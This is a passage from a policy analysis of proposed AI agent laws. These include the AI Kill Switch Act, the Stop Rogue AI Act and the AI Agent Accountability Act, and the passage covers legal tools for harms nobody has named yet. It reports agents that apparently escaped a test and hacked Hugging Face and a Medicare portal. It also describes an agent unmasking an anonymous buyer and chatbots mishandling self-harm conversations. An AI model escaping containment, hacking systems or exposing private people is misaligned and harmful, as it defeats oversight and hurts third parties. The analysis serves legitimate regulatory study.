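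None of the four kinds of incident requires a break-in, so the bill covers agent behaviour more generally. But it might not cover the breach that its sponsors cited, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit. The date stamp may explain this, since the drafters probably didn't have an escape from a test in mind.

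The reporting duty would also have done little to help Australia. The report would go to Homeland Security, and the bill exempts nonpublic information in it from freedom of information laws. The US government might have learned about the Medicare portal much earlier, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

The bill's main omission is harm from an agent that obeys its user. If a violent man asks an agent to find a former partner who has moved away, and it finds her, the bill doesn't cover the harm because the agent pursued the goal he intended. The bill also leaves out agents that run on cheaper models or come from smaller companies.

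### Two bills written after the breach

On September 3, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Sabin's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for organisations that deploy agents. The standards would explain how to find every agent on a network, check who built it and monitor what it does. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from Gottheimer's office, adds that organisations should be able to verify an agent's origin without relying on the vendor's word.

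The bill's scope is very broad because it covers agents whatever they are doing, but its duties are weak. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, unlike the driver's licence to which Gottheimer compared them. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as saying the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent" in the country. The bill would have federal civilian agencies apply the standards and push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

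Despite its title, the bill is largely about agents running without an organisation's knowledge. Its sponsors worry about agents that an employee switched on or a supplier built into other software. Standards like these might help a company spot unauthorised activity on its own systems, but they wouldn't require AI developers to contain their test agents, and they leave out harm to people outside the network. The guitar shop could keep a complete record of its agent, including who built it and every search it ran, and the agent could still work out who the buyer was.

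Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security, support the bill. Its standards are mostly voluntary, so companies have little reason to fight it. Lawler has argued against a pause in AI development and says the bill isn't about "stifling innovation".

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On September 29 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced plans for a bill on liability for agents, and the next day he chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, presented the bill as the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would make two groups liable, under both criminal and civil law:

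- **Operators** who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** who know, or should know, that their agent can hack, and who haven't put reasonable safeguards in place.

Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases under the bill, which addresses a gap in the law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that the need to prove intent can limit hacking laws because legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI presumably didn't intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. The bill would let a prosecutor rely on what the company should have known and what it failed to do.

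Many advanced models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so their developers would struggle to claim they didn't know this. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, as under Arkansas's law on AI-made intimate images. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm no matter how careful they had been.

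This is the only one of the four bills written specifically to address hacking, the act that made the news. It does not cover anything an agent can do without hacking, such as threatening a debtor, running a scam with a cloned voice or identifying an anonymous forum user from public posts.

### Australia, Singapore and Delaware

Australia's prime minister said the Medicare breach had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable". Information Age reports that by November the government was planning a crackdown on AI. That would be a change of direction, because the National AI Plan the government published in December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails ministers had been considering. A tougher hacking law wouldn't address the delay of about three months before the government learned of the breach, but a duty to notify victims would.

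In January 2026, before either breach, Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, and test the agent before and after they deploy it. This advice applies whether or not anyone has named a harmful use in advance. It would have given the guitar shop a reason to require approval before its agent emailed the buyer's employer, but the framework is voluntary, so the shop could have ignored it.

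NIST had started work on agent standards earlier in 2026, so part of the Stop Rogue AI Act's effect would be to set a deadline for that work.

Delaware has proposed a new kind of company in which an AI agent could manage daily business under close supervision, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026).

### Did "rogue AI" widen the agenda or narrow it?

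In 2026, a vivid event and a familiar phrase may have finally put general-purpose agents on lawmakers' agenda. Alternatively, the event may have narrowed their attention to hacking. The four bills give some support to both interpretations.

| Bill | Earliest known text or announcement | Does it cover the Hugging Face breach? | Does it cover conduct other than hacking? | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
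| AI AGENT Act | June 29 | Mostly no | Yes, on large platforms | Binding duties to users |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 13 | Unclear | Yes, if it is severe or unintended | Shutdown orders and large fines |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 3 | Only indirectly | Yes | Voluntary for most organisations |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | September 29 | Yes, if safeguards were inadequate | No | Criminal and civil liability |

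Warner and Lieu had drafts before the public knew about the breach, which is a problem for the first reading. At least a few members of Congress were already considering agents. The breach seems to have brought those bills more attention and a new justification. Sabin, for example, lists Warner's competition bill among congressional attempts to make agents more transparent and secure.

After July, though, the debate spread well beyond computer security. By mid-September Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). This was probably the testing bill Blumenthal promoted at the September hearing. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI for dangers including loss of control and "a significant erosion of civil liberties".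 In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The breach was not the only reason for the new interest in general-purpose AI. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated over a broad AI safety bill in the Senate, and sources told Semafor that the main motive for those talks was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that a race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

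The main evidence for the second reading comes from Hawley. He called the hearing to discuss attacks by agents, and his examples of harm were a hospital emergency room and a bank that an agent had shut down. His bill with Murphy covers only hacking. But even at that hearing, some senators raised other subjects. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, spoke about fraud and harm to children, and Democrats asked for mandatory safety standards.

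Lawmakers may also have focused on hacking as much because of an old statute as because of the headlines. Hacking was already a crime, and the breach exposed a small, visible gap in the law, much like the one Virginia filled for sexual deepfakes. No existing statute is as easy to amend to cover an agent that identifies strangers.

The first reading fits the range of proposals better, but the second fits the toughest bill that followed the breach. The Stop Rogue AI Act covers almost any agent but requires little, while the Accountability Act includes prison penalties but covers only one kind of act. This pattern would make sense if broad duties attract more opposition, but two bills aren't enough to establish that.

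The phrase "rogue AI" may also have narrowed the debate by drawing attention to agents that act against the wishes of the people in charge of them. The guitar shop's agent did what its owner asked. None of the four bills would give the buyer a remedy. Trahan's CLAIM Act might make it easier for someone in the buyer's position to sue, but that person would still have to show a legal wrong, and American law mostly permits the identification.

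### Have any of the bills passed?

None of the four bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Warner's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It isn't clear whether Hawley and Murphy formally introduced theirs. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they did, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it.

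Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act that year because AI agents were still hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). But Sabin noted in September that AI bills had gained little traction in that Congress, and LaCasse thought the chance of passing any AI safety bill before the November elections might be remote.

President Trump and many Republicans wanted to hold back on regulation to compete with China, and most of Hawley's Republican colleagues took a similar line at the hearing. The day before, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". A shortage of vivid cases or names had little to do with the delay. Industry opposition can't fully explain it either, because OpenAI was by then asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

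Lawmakers responded to the incidents with more bills but no new laws. This is roughly what we would expect if publicity mainly affects which bills legislators write, but it is weak evidence for that explanation because Congress rarely passes AI laws of any kind.

California enacted two laws in September that could affect the models inside agents. SB 813 has the state designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law is specifically about agents or requires a kill switch. The breach can't have prompted SB 813, which dates from 2025.

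The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of the four federal bills that hasn't passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

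## How can law cover uses that nobody has named yet?

Legislators had this problem long before AI, with drugs, music players and cars, which all kept changing after the laws about them passed. Most of the tools lawmakers tried then are available for AI agents now. The guitar shop's agent is a useful test because no American law clearly covers the main thing it did to the buyer, which was to use public posts to identify who was behind an anonymous account.

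### Define the effect instead of the technique

The simplest tool is a law that prohibits a result, however someone brings it about. Much of criminal law already works this way. Bennett Moses, in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Florida's and Minnesota's laws on fake sexual images take the same approach.

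Lawyers call this technology-neutral drafting. The main argument for it is that laws that name a technology can quickly become outdated. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, an American law on devices that copy music. Its drafters didn't expect people to listen to music on computers, and they excluded recordings saved to a hard drive. The Act therefore didn't cover MP3 players, and it was obsolete in less than six years.

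Laws that name the businesses they regulate can also leave gaps. Some American privacy laws restrict what libraries, bookstores or banks may do with personal information, while data brokers collect much the same information outside those rules. Such gaps help explain how the guitar shop's agent could buy a home address.

Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, argues for technology-neutral rules in surveillance law, where a 1986 statute still governs investigators' access to people's communications. The statute required a warrant for recent emails on a server, but only a subpoena for those more than 180 days old. As Crootof and Ard explain, this made some sense when people downloaded their emails and deleted them from the server, but hardly anyone does that now.

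#### The case for naming the technology

Law professor Paul Ohm has argued against technology neutrality. A law that covers only telephones effectively expires when people move to the internet, so lawmakers have to think again. Crootof and Ard add that specific rules are clearer. People know what a ban on AK-47s in a park means, but a ban on "activities that might hurt others" leaves most of the decision to police and judges. Clarity matters most in criminal law, where people can go to prison for misjudging what a rule prohibits.

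Brad Greenberg makes a related argument about American copyright law, which covers copying by any method "now known or later developed". Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out the four problems that Greenberg sees:

- Legislators can't predict what it will cost to apply an old rule to a new technology.
- The edges of a broad rule are unclear, and legislators leave them unclear because they assume the rule needs no updating.
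- Judges apply the same neutral words differently, depending on which older technology they compare the new one to.
- Neutrality tends to favour established businesses over new ones.

Greenberg proposes that Congress list categories of technology and that an agency decide whether a new device belongs in one. If the device fit no category, its maker could usually still use copyrighted works by paying a fee set by the agency. Linford accepts most of Greenberg's criticism but doubts the remedy, because every category has unclear boundaries and courts would have to compare each new device with several definitions instead of one.

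Much of this dispute depends on whether legislators update their laws. If they do, specific rules are better, because each version can fit the technology of its time. Texas did rewrite its deepfake definition, but the 180-day email rule stayed in force for decades after the habits it was based on had changed. It didn't expire in the way Ohm describes, because people still used email. A specific law lapses only when people switch to something outside its wording, so it can stay in force and do harm if they start using the same technology differently.

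#### How general can a rule be?

Technology-neutral wording also has an unavoidable limit. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, illustrates this with a hypothetical rule that all cars must have anti-lock brakes. A fairer version would require every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road, whatever brakes it used. But that would still reject a car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off anything it hit. The only rule that treats every future invention fairly is something like "all must act so as to preserve human life", which gives a carmaker no guidance. She advises drafters to aim at the most general goal that still works as a rule.

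For the guitar shop's agent, the same exercise might go like this:

1. **Nobody may use a language model to link an anonymous account to a name.** This covers the shop, but not the next technique.
2. **Nobody may identify an anonymous author without consent.** This covers any technique. It also covers a reporter exposing a lobbyist's fake accounts, and a friend who recognises someone's jokes.
3. **Everyone must respect other people's privacy.** This is too vague to tell the shop's owner what to do.

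The middle version comes closest to working, but it needs exceptions. Limiting it to people who intend to harass someone would exempt the reporter, but also the shop, which only wants its money.

### Lists that an agency can update

Bennett Moses thinks legislatures should set a fairly general goal and leave the details to an agency, which can change outdated rules faster. When she wrote, American courts also had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, so an American legislature that wants an agency to update a list now has to grant that power clearly.

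Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission add to the list of high-risk uses without a new law, and the Commission has to review the list every year. The European Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. The Commission doesn't appear to have added anything yet.

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a new use only if it is at least as risky as those already listed and belongs to one of eight areas in the Act, such as employment, education or law enforcement. If police forces started using agents to unmask anonymous protesters, the Commission could probably add that. A guitar shop unmasking a customer is harder to place, because the nearest area is access to essential services, which doesn't cover buying a guitar. Adding a new area would require negotiating an amendment to the Act.

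An updatable list still covers only named uses. Officials can name a new use in months instead of years, but they have to notice it first.

An agency can also keep a list of exceptions. American copyright law generally prohibits breaking the digital locks on films and software, and officials consider requests for exemptions every three years. Crootof and Ard count exemptions for 14 classes of works, though they cite many scholars who think the process serves the public poorly. A ban on identifying anonymous authors could work the same way, with an agency adding exceptions for reporters and harassment victims. Anyone with a good reason the agency hadn't yet considered would have to wait or risk a penalty.

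### What happened when Britain banned drugs by their effect?

Drug regulators have the longest experience with people who redesign a product to keep it off a list. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls drugs by naming them or describing a family of similar molecules. A chemist who changes the molecule enough has a legal product until the government adds it to the list. By 2014 Europe's drug monitoring agency was recording about two new substances a week. British shops sold them openly as "legal highs", often in packets marked unfit for human consumption.

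Governments first tried to update their lists of banned drugs faster and make them cover more substances. From 2011, British ministers could ban a new substance for up to a year while experts studied it. A 1986 US law treats a substance as illegal if its structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a listed drug. The law covers molecules nobody has named, but prosecutors have to prove the similarity, and chemists can disagree about it.

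Ireland passed a general ban on psychoactive substances in 2010, and Britain followed with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. The British Act covers any substance that can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that other laws already control. People who make, sell or import any other such substance for human consumption face up to seven years in prison. Possession for personal use isn't an offence, except in prison.

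The definition caused problems almost immediately. The government's advisers concluded that poppers, which widen blood vessels, affect the brain only indirectly and so fell outside the Act. In 2018 the Court of Appeal cast doubt on that conclusion when it took the view that indirect effects could count. Two prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed in 2017 because the gas is also a medicine. The Court of Appeal later ruled that canisters sold for fun weren't medicinal products. In 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the old list by name, partly so that police could act against people who possessed it.

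The Home Office's evaluation, published in November 2018, found that open sale had largely ended and that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the products. The share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6% to 1.2% between the 2015/16 and 2016/17 surveys. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of this the Act caused, but the shop closures are hard to explain any other way.

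Other outcomes got worse or didn't improve. Street dealers took over much of the supply, and the evaluation reported signs that synthetic cannabinoids, the most harmful group, had become stronger. Homeless people and prisoners kept using them heavily. Some users may have switched to other dangerous drugs, and chemists kept producing new substances. Deaths in England and Wales involving the new substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but rose to 125 in 2018, according to official statistics released after the evaluation.

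The general ban therefore worked best against businesses that sold openly, and it gave the least protection to the people at greatest risk. A similar ban on services that unmask anonymous people would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. It could close a website that openly sells the service, but someone could still ask a general-purpose agent to unmask a person.

A catch-all law for AI as a whole would be much harder to write. Britain could define its target by one property, an effect on the nervous system, and exempt the everyday products that share it with a short list. Harmful uses of agents have no such common property. A ban on software that "can be used to harm someone" would cover every agent, so the exemptions would have to include most of what people do at work.

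### Liability for whatever the agent does

Liability law can cover uses that nobody has listed, because courts judge particular harms after they happen. Crootof and Ard describe how American courts handled injuries from factory and railway machines during the Industrial Revolution. At first, victims only had to show that a defendant caused the injury. In response to a surge in cases, and possibly to protect young industries, judges began to require proof that the defendant had also been careless. Judges could make this change without a new statute for each machine, but it made compensation much harder for victims to win.

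When people are sued over an AI agent's actions, they can offer a new excuse, that nobody told the agent to do what it did. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defences, such as that the AI didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. No published rulings appear to depend on the law yet.

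Suppose the agent, without being asked, told the buyer's employer that the buyer was a thief. If the buyer sued for defamation in California, AB 316 would prevent the shop from using the agent's autonomy as a defence. But the law only removes that defence and doesn't make any previously lawful act unlawful, so it wouldn't prohibit the identification.

The EU has changed its product liability rules more substantially. A new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Proving a defect can still be hard with an AI system, so a court can presume one if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.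 A company also stays responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. If a faulty agent erased someone's family photos, they could claim. According to the directive's introductory text, invasion of privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss aren't enough by themselves. The guitar buyer could claim only after developing something like a diagnosable anxiety disorder, and would still have to show that the agent was defective.

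Liability therefore suits unnamed uses better than new kinds of harm. It can cover a new way of injuring or defaming someone because courts already recognise those harms. But victims must find out what happened, and liability helps them only afterwards, although the prospect of lawsuits may make developers more careful.

### Put the duty on the largest developers

An entity-based rule could make the largest developers responsible for finding new risks, since they know far more than legislators about what their customers are doing. The state frontier laws already do this partly through their revenue thresholds, but they direct companies to look for catastrophic risks.

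The EU has tried a broader version on social media and search engines. Under the Digital Services Act, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose to fundamental rights, elections and children, among other things. This duty covers harms that the Act doesn't name. But the first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for more specific breaches, including a misleading verification badge and poor access to data for researchers. Proving that a badge misleads people is probably easier than proving that a company should have done more about a risk to elections.

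A large developer under such a duty might have to test how easily its agents can identify anonymous people, and make the agents refuse the most dangerous requests. The refusals would apply to every customer at once. They would also hinder people with good reasons to ask, and others could still get around them by splitting a request into smaller ones.

Small companies and people who publish models for free download would escape the duty. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes why this can matter. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended its tests, and regulators knew whom to investigate. Nobody could recall deepfake tools, and regulators had no single company to investigate, because developers had copied the tools thousands of times.

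The same paper finds that deepfake incidents fell after a TikTok policy of August 2020, adjusting for publicity and the availability of tools, while later measures such as the AI Act had no effect or the opposite effect. This is only weak evidence for rules aimed at a few large companies, because the incidents come from press reports and availability is measured by how many times people bookmarked eight face-swapping projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

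How serious the gap is depends on who misuses agents. The guitar shop's owner would probably use whatever popular product was already on the computer, and a rule on large developers would cover it. A stalker whose request had been refused might make the effort to install an unrestricted model.

### Find the pattern before it has a name

The remaining tools collect information rather than prohibit anything, so that officials might notice a new kind of harm before the press reports it. Incident reporting rules require companies to tell the government what went wrong. Identifiers show which agent did something and who is responsible for that agent, and logs record the agent's steps.

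#### Who has to report?

AI reporting duties are still narrow. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), only the EU, California and New York had AI-specific reporting laws as of May 2026, and New York's takes effect in 2027. Illinois has since joined them. The state laws apply to a handful of developers and mainly cover catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control. The EU's rules apply to more companies but leave out many harms that most people would call serious, and nobody has to combine or publish the reports.

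Near misses are especially useful for spotting new problems because they reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report them in any of the documents it examined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models defines near misses, but the developer decides whether one is important enough to report. Guidance for South Korea's financial sector is stricter and requires a report even if there is only a concern that an incident may happen. India's guidelines try to encourage honesty by promising that reports to a national database won't lead to penalties.

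There is also no agreement on what a report should contain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some details, such as how many users an incident harmed, may be hard to know by the report's deadline. Agents make reporting harder still because they can act in several countries during one task, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that the reports could leak sensitive data or help attackers learn to avoid detection.

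#### What do the existing databases miss?

Because little reporting is mandatory, researchers rely on public databases built mostly from news stories. One of these can be checked against better data in California, a rare case where companies testing self-driving cars must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which anyone can contribute to, from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a single month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a single month.

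The correlation between the two sets of figures was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for delays in reporting raised it to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Some of the mismatch is expected because newspapers have little reason to report a scraped bumper. But with a correlation this weak, you can't use the number of news stories to tell whether collisions are rising or falling.

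Some harms are more likely than others to get into the database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass. Someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was responsible, record it and report it, and then whoever runs the database has to pick it up and decide that it fits. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer who complains publicly is likely to pass. In their example of a harm that probably won't, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender quietly replaces it.

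The guitar buyer's case would probably fail at the first two filters. The buyer sees only an email from the shop that a person could have written. The shop has no reason to report that it used an agent, and a $1,500 debt is too small to make the news.

Other studies from 2026 find similar problems:

- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), on 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce an event that anyone can report. None of the incidents includes a child's own account.
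- *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclosed to investors, notes that the databases contain too many cases about large, English-speaking companies.
- *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suspects that underreporting is by far the larger problem.

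This bias could carry over into legislation. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Those with no known developer or operator, which were mostly deepfakes, seemed to prompt the greatest demand for a response and new laws. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew little or no formal response. A legislature that used such a database to look for neglected harms would mostly find harms it had already heard about.

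Incident counts can mislead even when the harm is well known. Mengesha and colleagues found two entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, and 12 for 2025, in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them. They also estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of the roughly 4 million conversations Americans had with them about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and in 4 million of roughly 12 million in 2025. The share of bad responses fell from 60% to about a third, even though the total rose. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, but they show why a regulator needs to know how much people use a system as well as how often it fails.

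A better reporting system would resemble California's for self-driving cars, with mandatory reports of minor events and a measure of how much the systems are used. California's works because a collision is easy to recognise, but nobody has an equally simple test for when an AI agent has harmed someone.

#### Identifiers and logs

Logs could reveal some harms that no victim reports. If an auditor took a random sample of tasks from a large provider and found that one in 500 was an attempt to identify an anonymous stranger, legislators would learn about the practice even if it had no name and no famous case. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, generally for at least six months. But the guitar shop's agent might not count as high-risk, and the Act doesn't provide for random sampling of this kind.

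Sampling would also put people's privacy at risk, because the logs contain what they asked their agents to do. Auditors could remove names first, but the research on anonymous posts suggests that this may not hide who wrote something.

A company could also alter its logs after an incident. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing evidence of the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite, so that an investigator can check whether anyone has changed them. According to the paper, this evidence can support a report to a regulator, but it can't establish whether an incident is reportable or who the responsible operator was. It also can't show that the company recorded everything.

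An identifier would help establish who was responsible. An agent could attach a code to each email or website visit, and a regulator could trace that code to the agent's provider and user, much as a licence plate leads to a car's owner. The Stop Rogue AI Act would take a step towards this with voluntary standards. In the guitar buyer's case, a code in the email would at least show that an agent had sent it. The forum could also have spotted the agent reading hundreds of old posts.

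American drone rules show that issuing identifiers isn't enough. Most registered drones must broadcast an identification signal, which lets police find an operator whatever the drone is doing. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that many local police forces knew little about the system or how to use it. With AI agents, people who run their own software could also leave the identifier out.

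### What does each tool cost?

| Tool | Vagueness | Burden | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the effect | Increases as the rule gets broader | Falls on anyone who might cause the effect, including for good reasons | Courts decide case by case |
| Updatable list | Low | Limited to the listed uses | An agency has to notice the use and have the power to add it |
| Catch-all ban with exemptions | Low only if one property defines the target | Heavy for harmless products near the boundary | Works on open sellers, much less on hidden ones |
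| Liability | High until courts have decided enough cases | Spread among developers and users, partly through insurance | Victims have to discover the harm and pay for a lawsuit |
| Duties on large developers | Clear about who must act, less clear about what is enough | Concentrated on a few rich companies | Few companies to supervise, but small and open developers escape |
| Reports, identifiers and logs | Low for collisions, high for "serious incidents" | Staff time, storage and loss of users' privacy | Someone has to read the information and act on it |

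The acceptable level of vagueness in a law depends on the penalty. Britain's drug ban could send people to prison, so it mattered a lot whether it covered poppers. A duty to assess risks can be vaguer, because a company that misreads it will usually get a warning or a fine.

The burden also affects whether a law passes. A general rule against identifying anonymous people would affect newspapers, police, debt collectors and employers, so it might meet the same broad resistance as Colorado's discrimination law. Duties on a few large developers would have fewer opponents, though wealthy ones.

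Enforcement is the main weakness for small harms like the guitar buyer's. Four of the six tools could apply to the shop's identification of the buyer: a rule on the effect, a ban with exemptions, duties on large developers, and logs. Only the last two would work without the buyer finding out and complaining. Sampled logs could show legislators that shops were identifying buyers this way, and legislators would then have to decide whether to allow it. By then they could write an ordinary use-based rule, such as requiring a creditor to get a court order before unmasking a debtor. The shop would probably have needed such an order before it had an agent.
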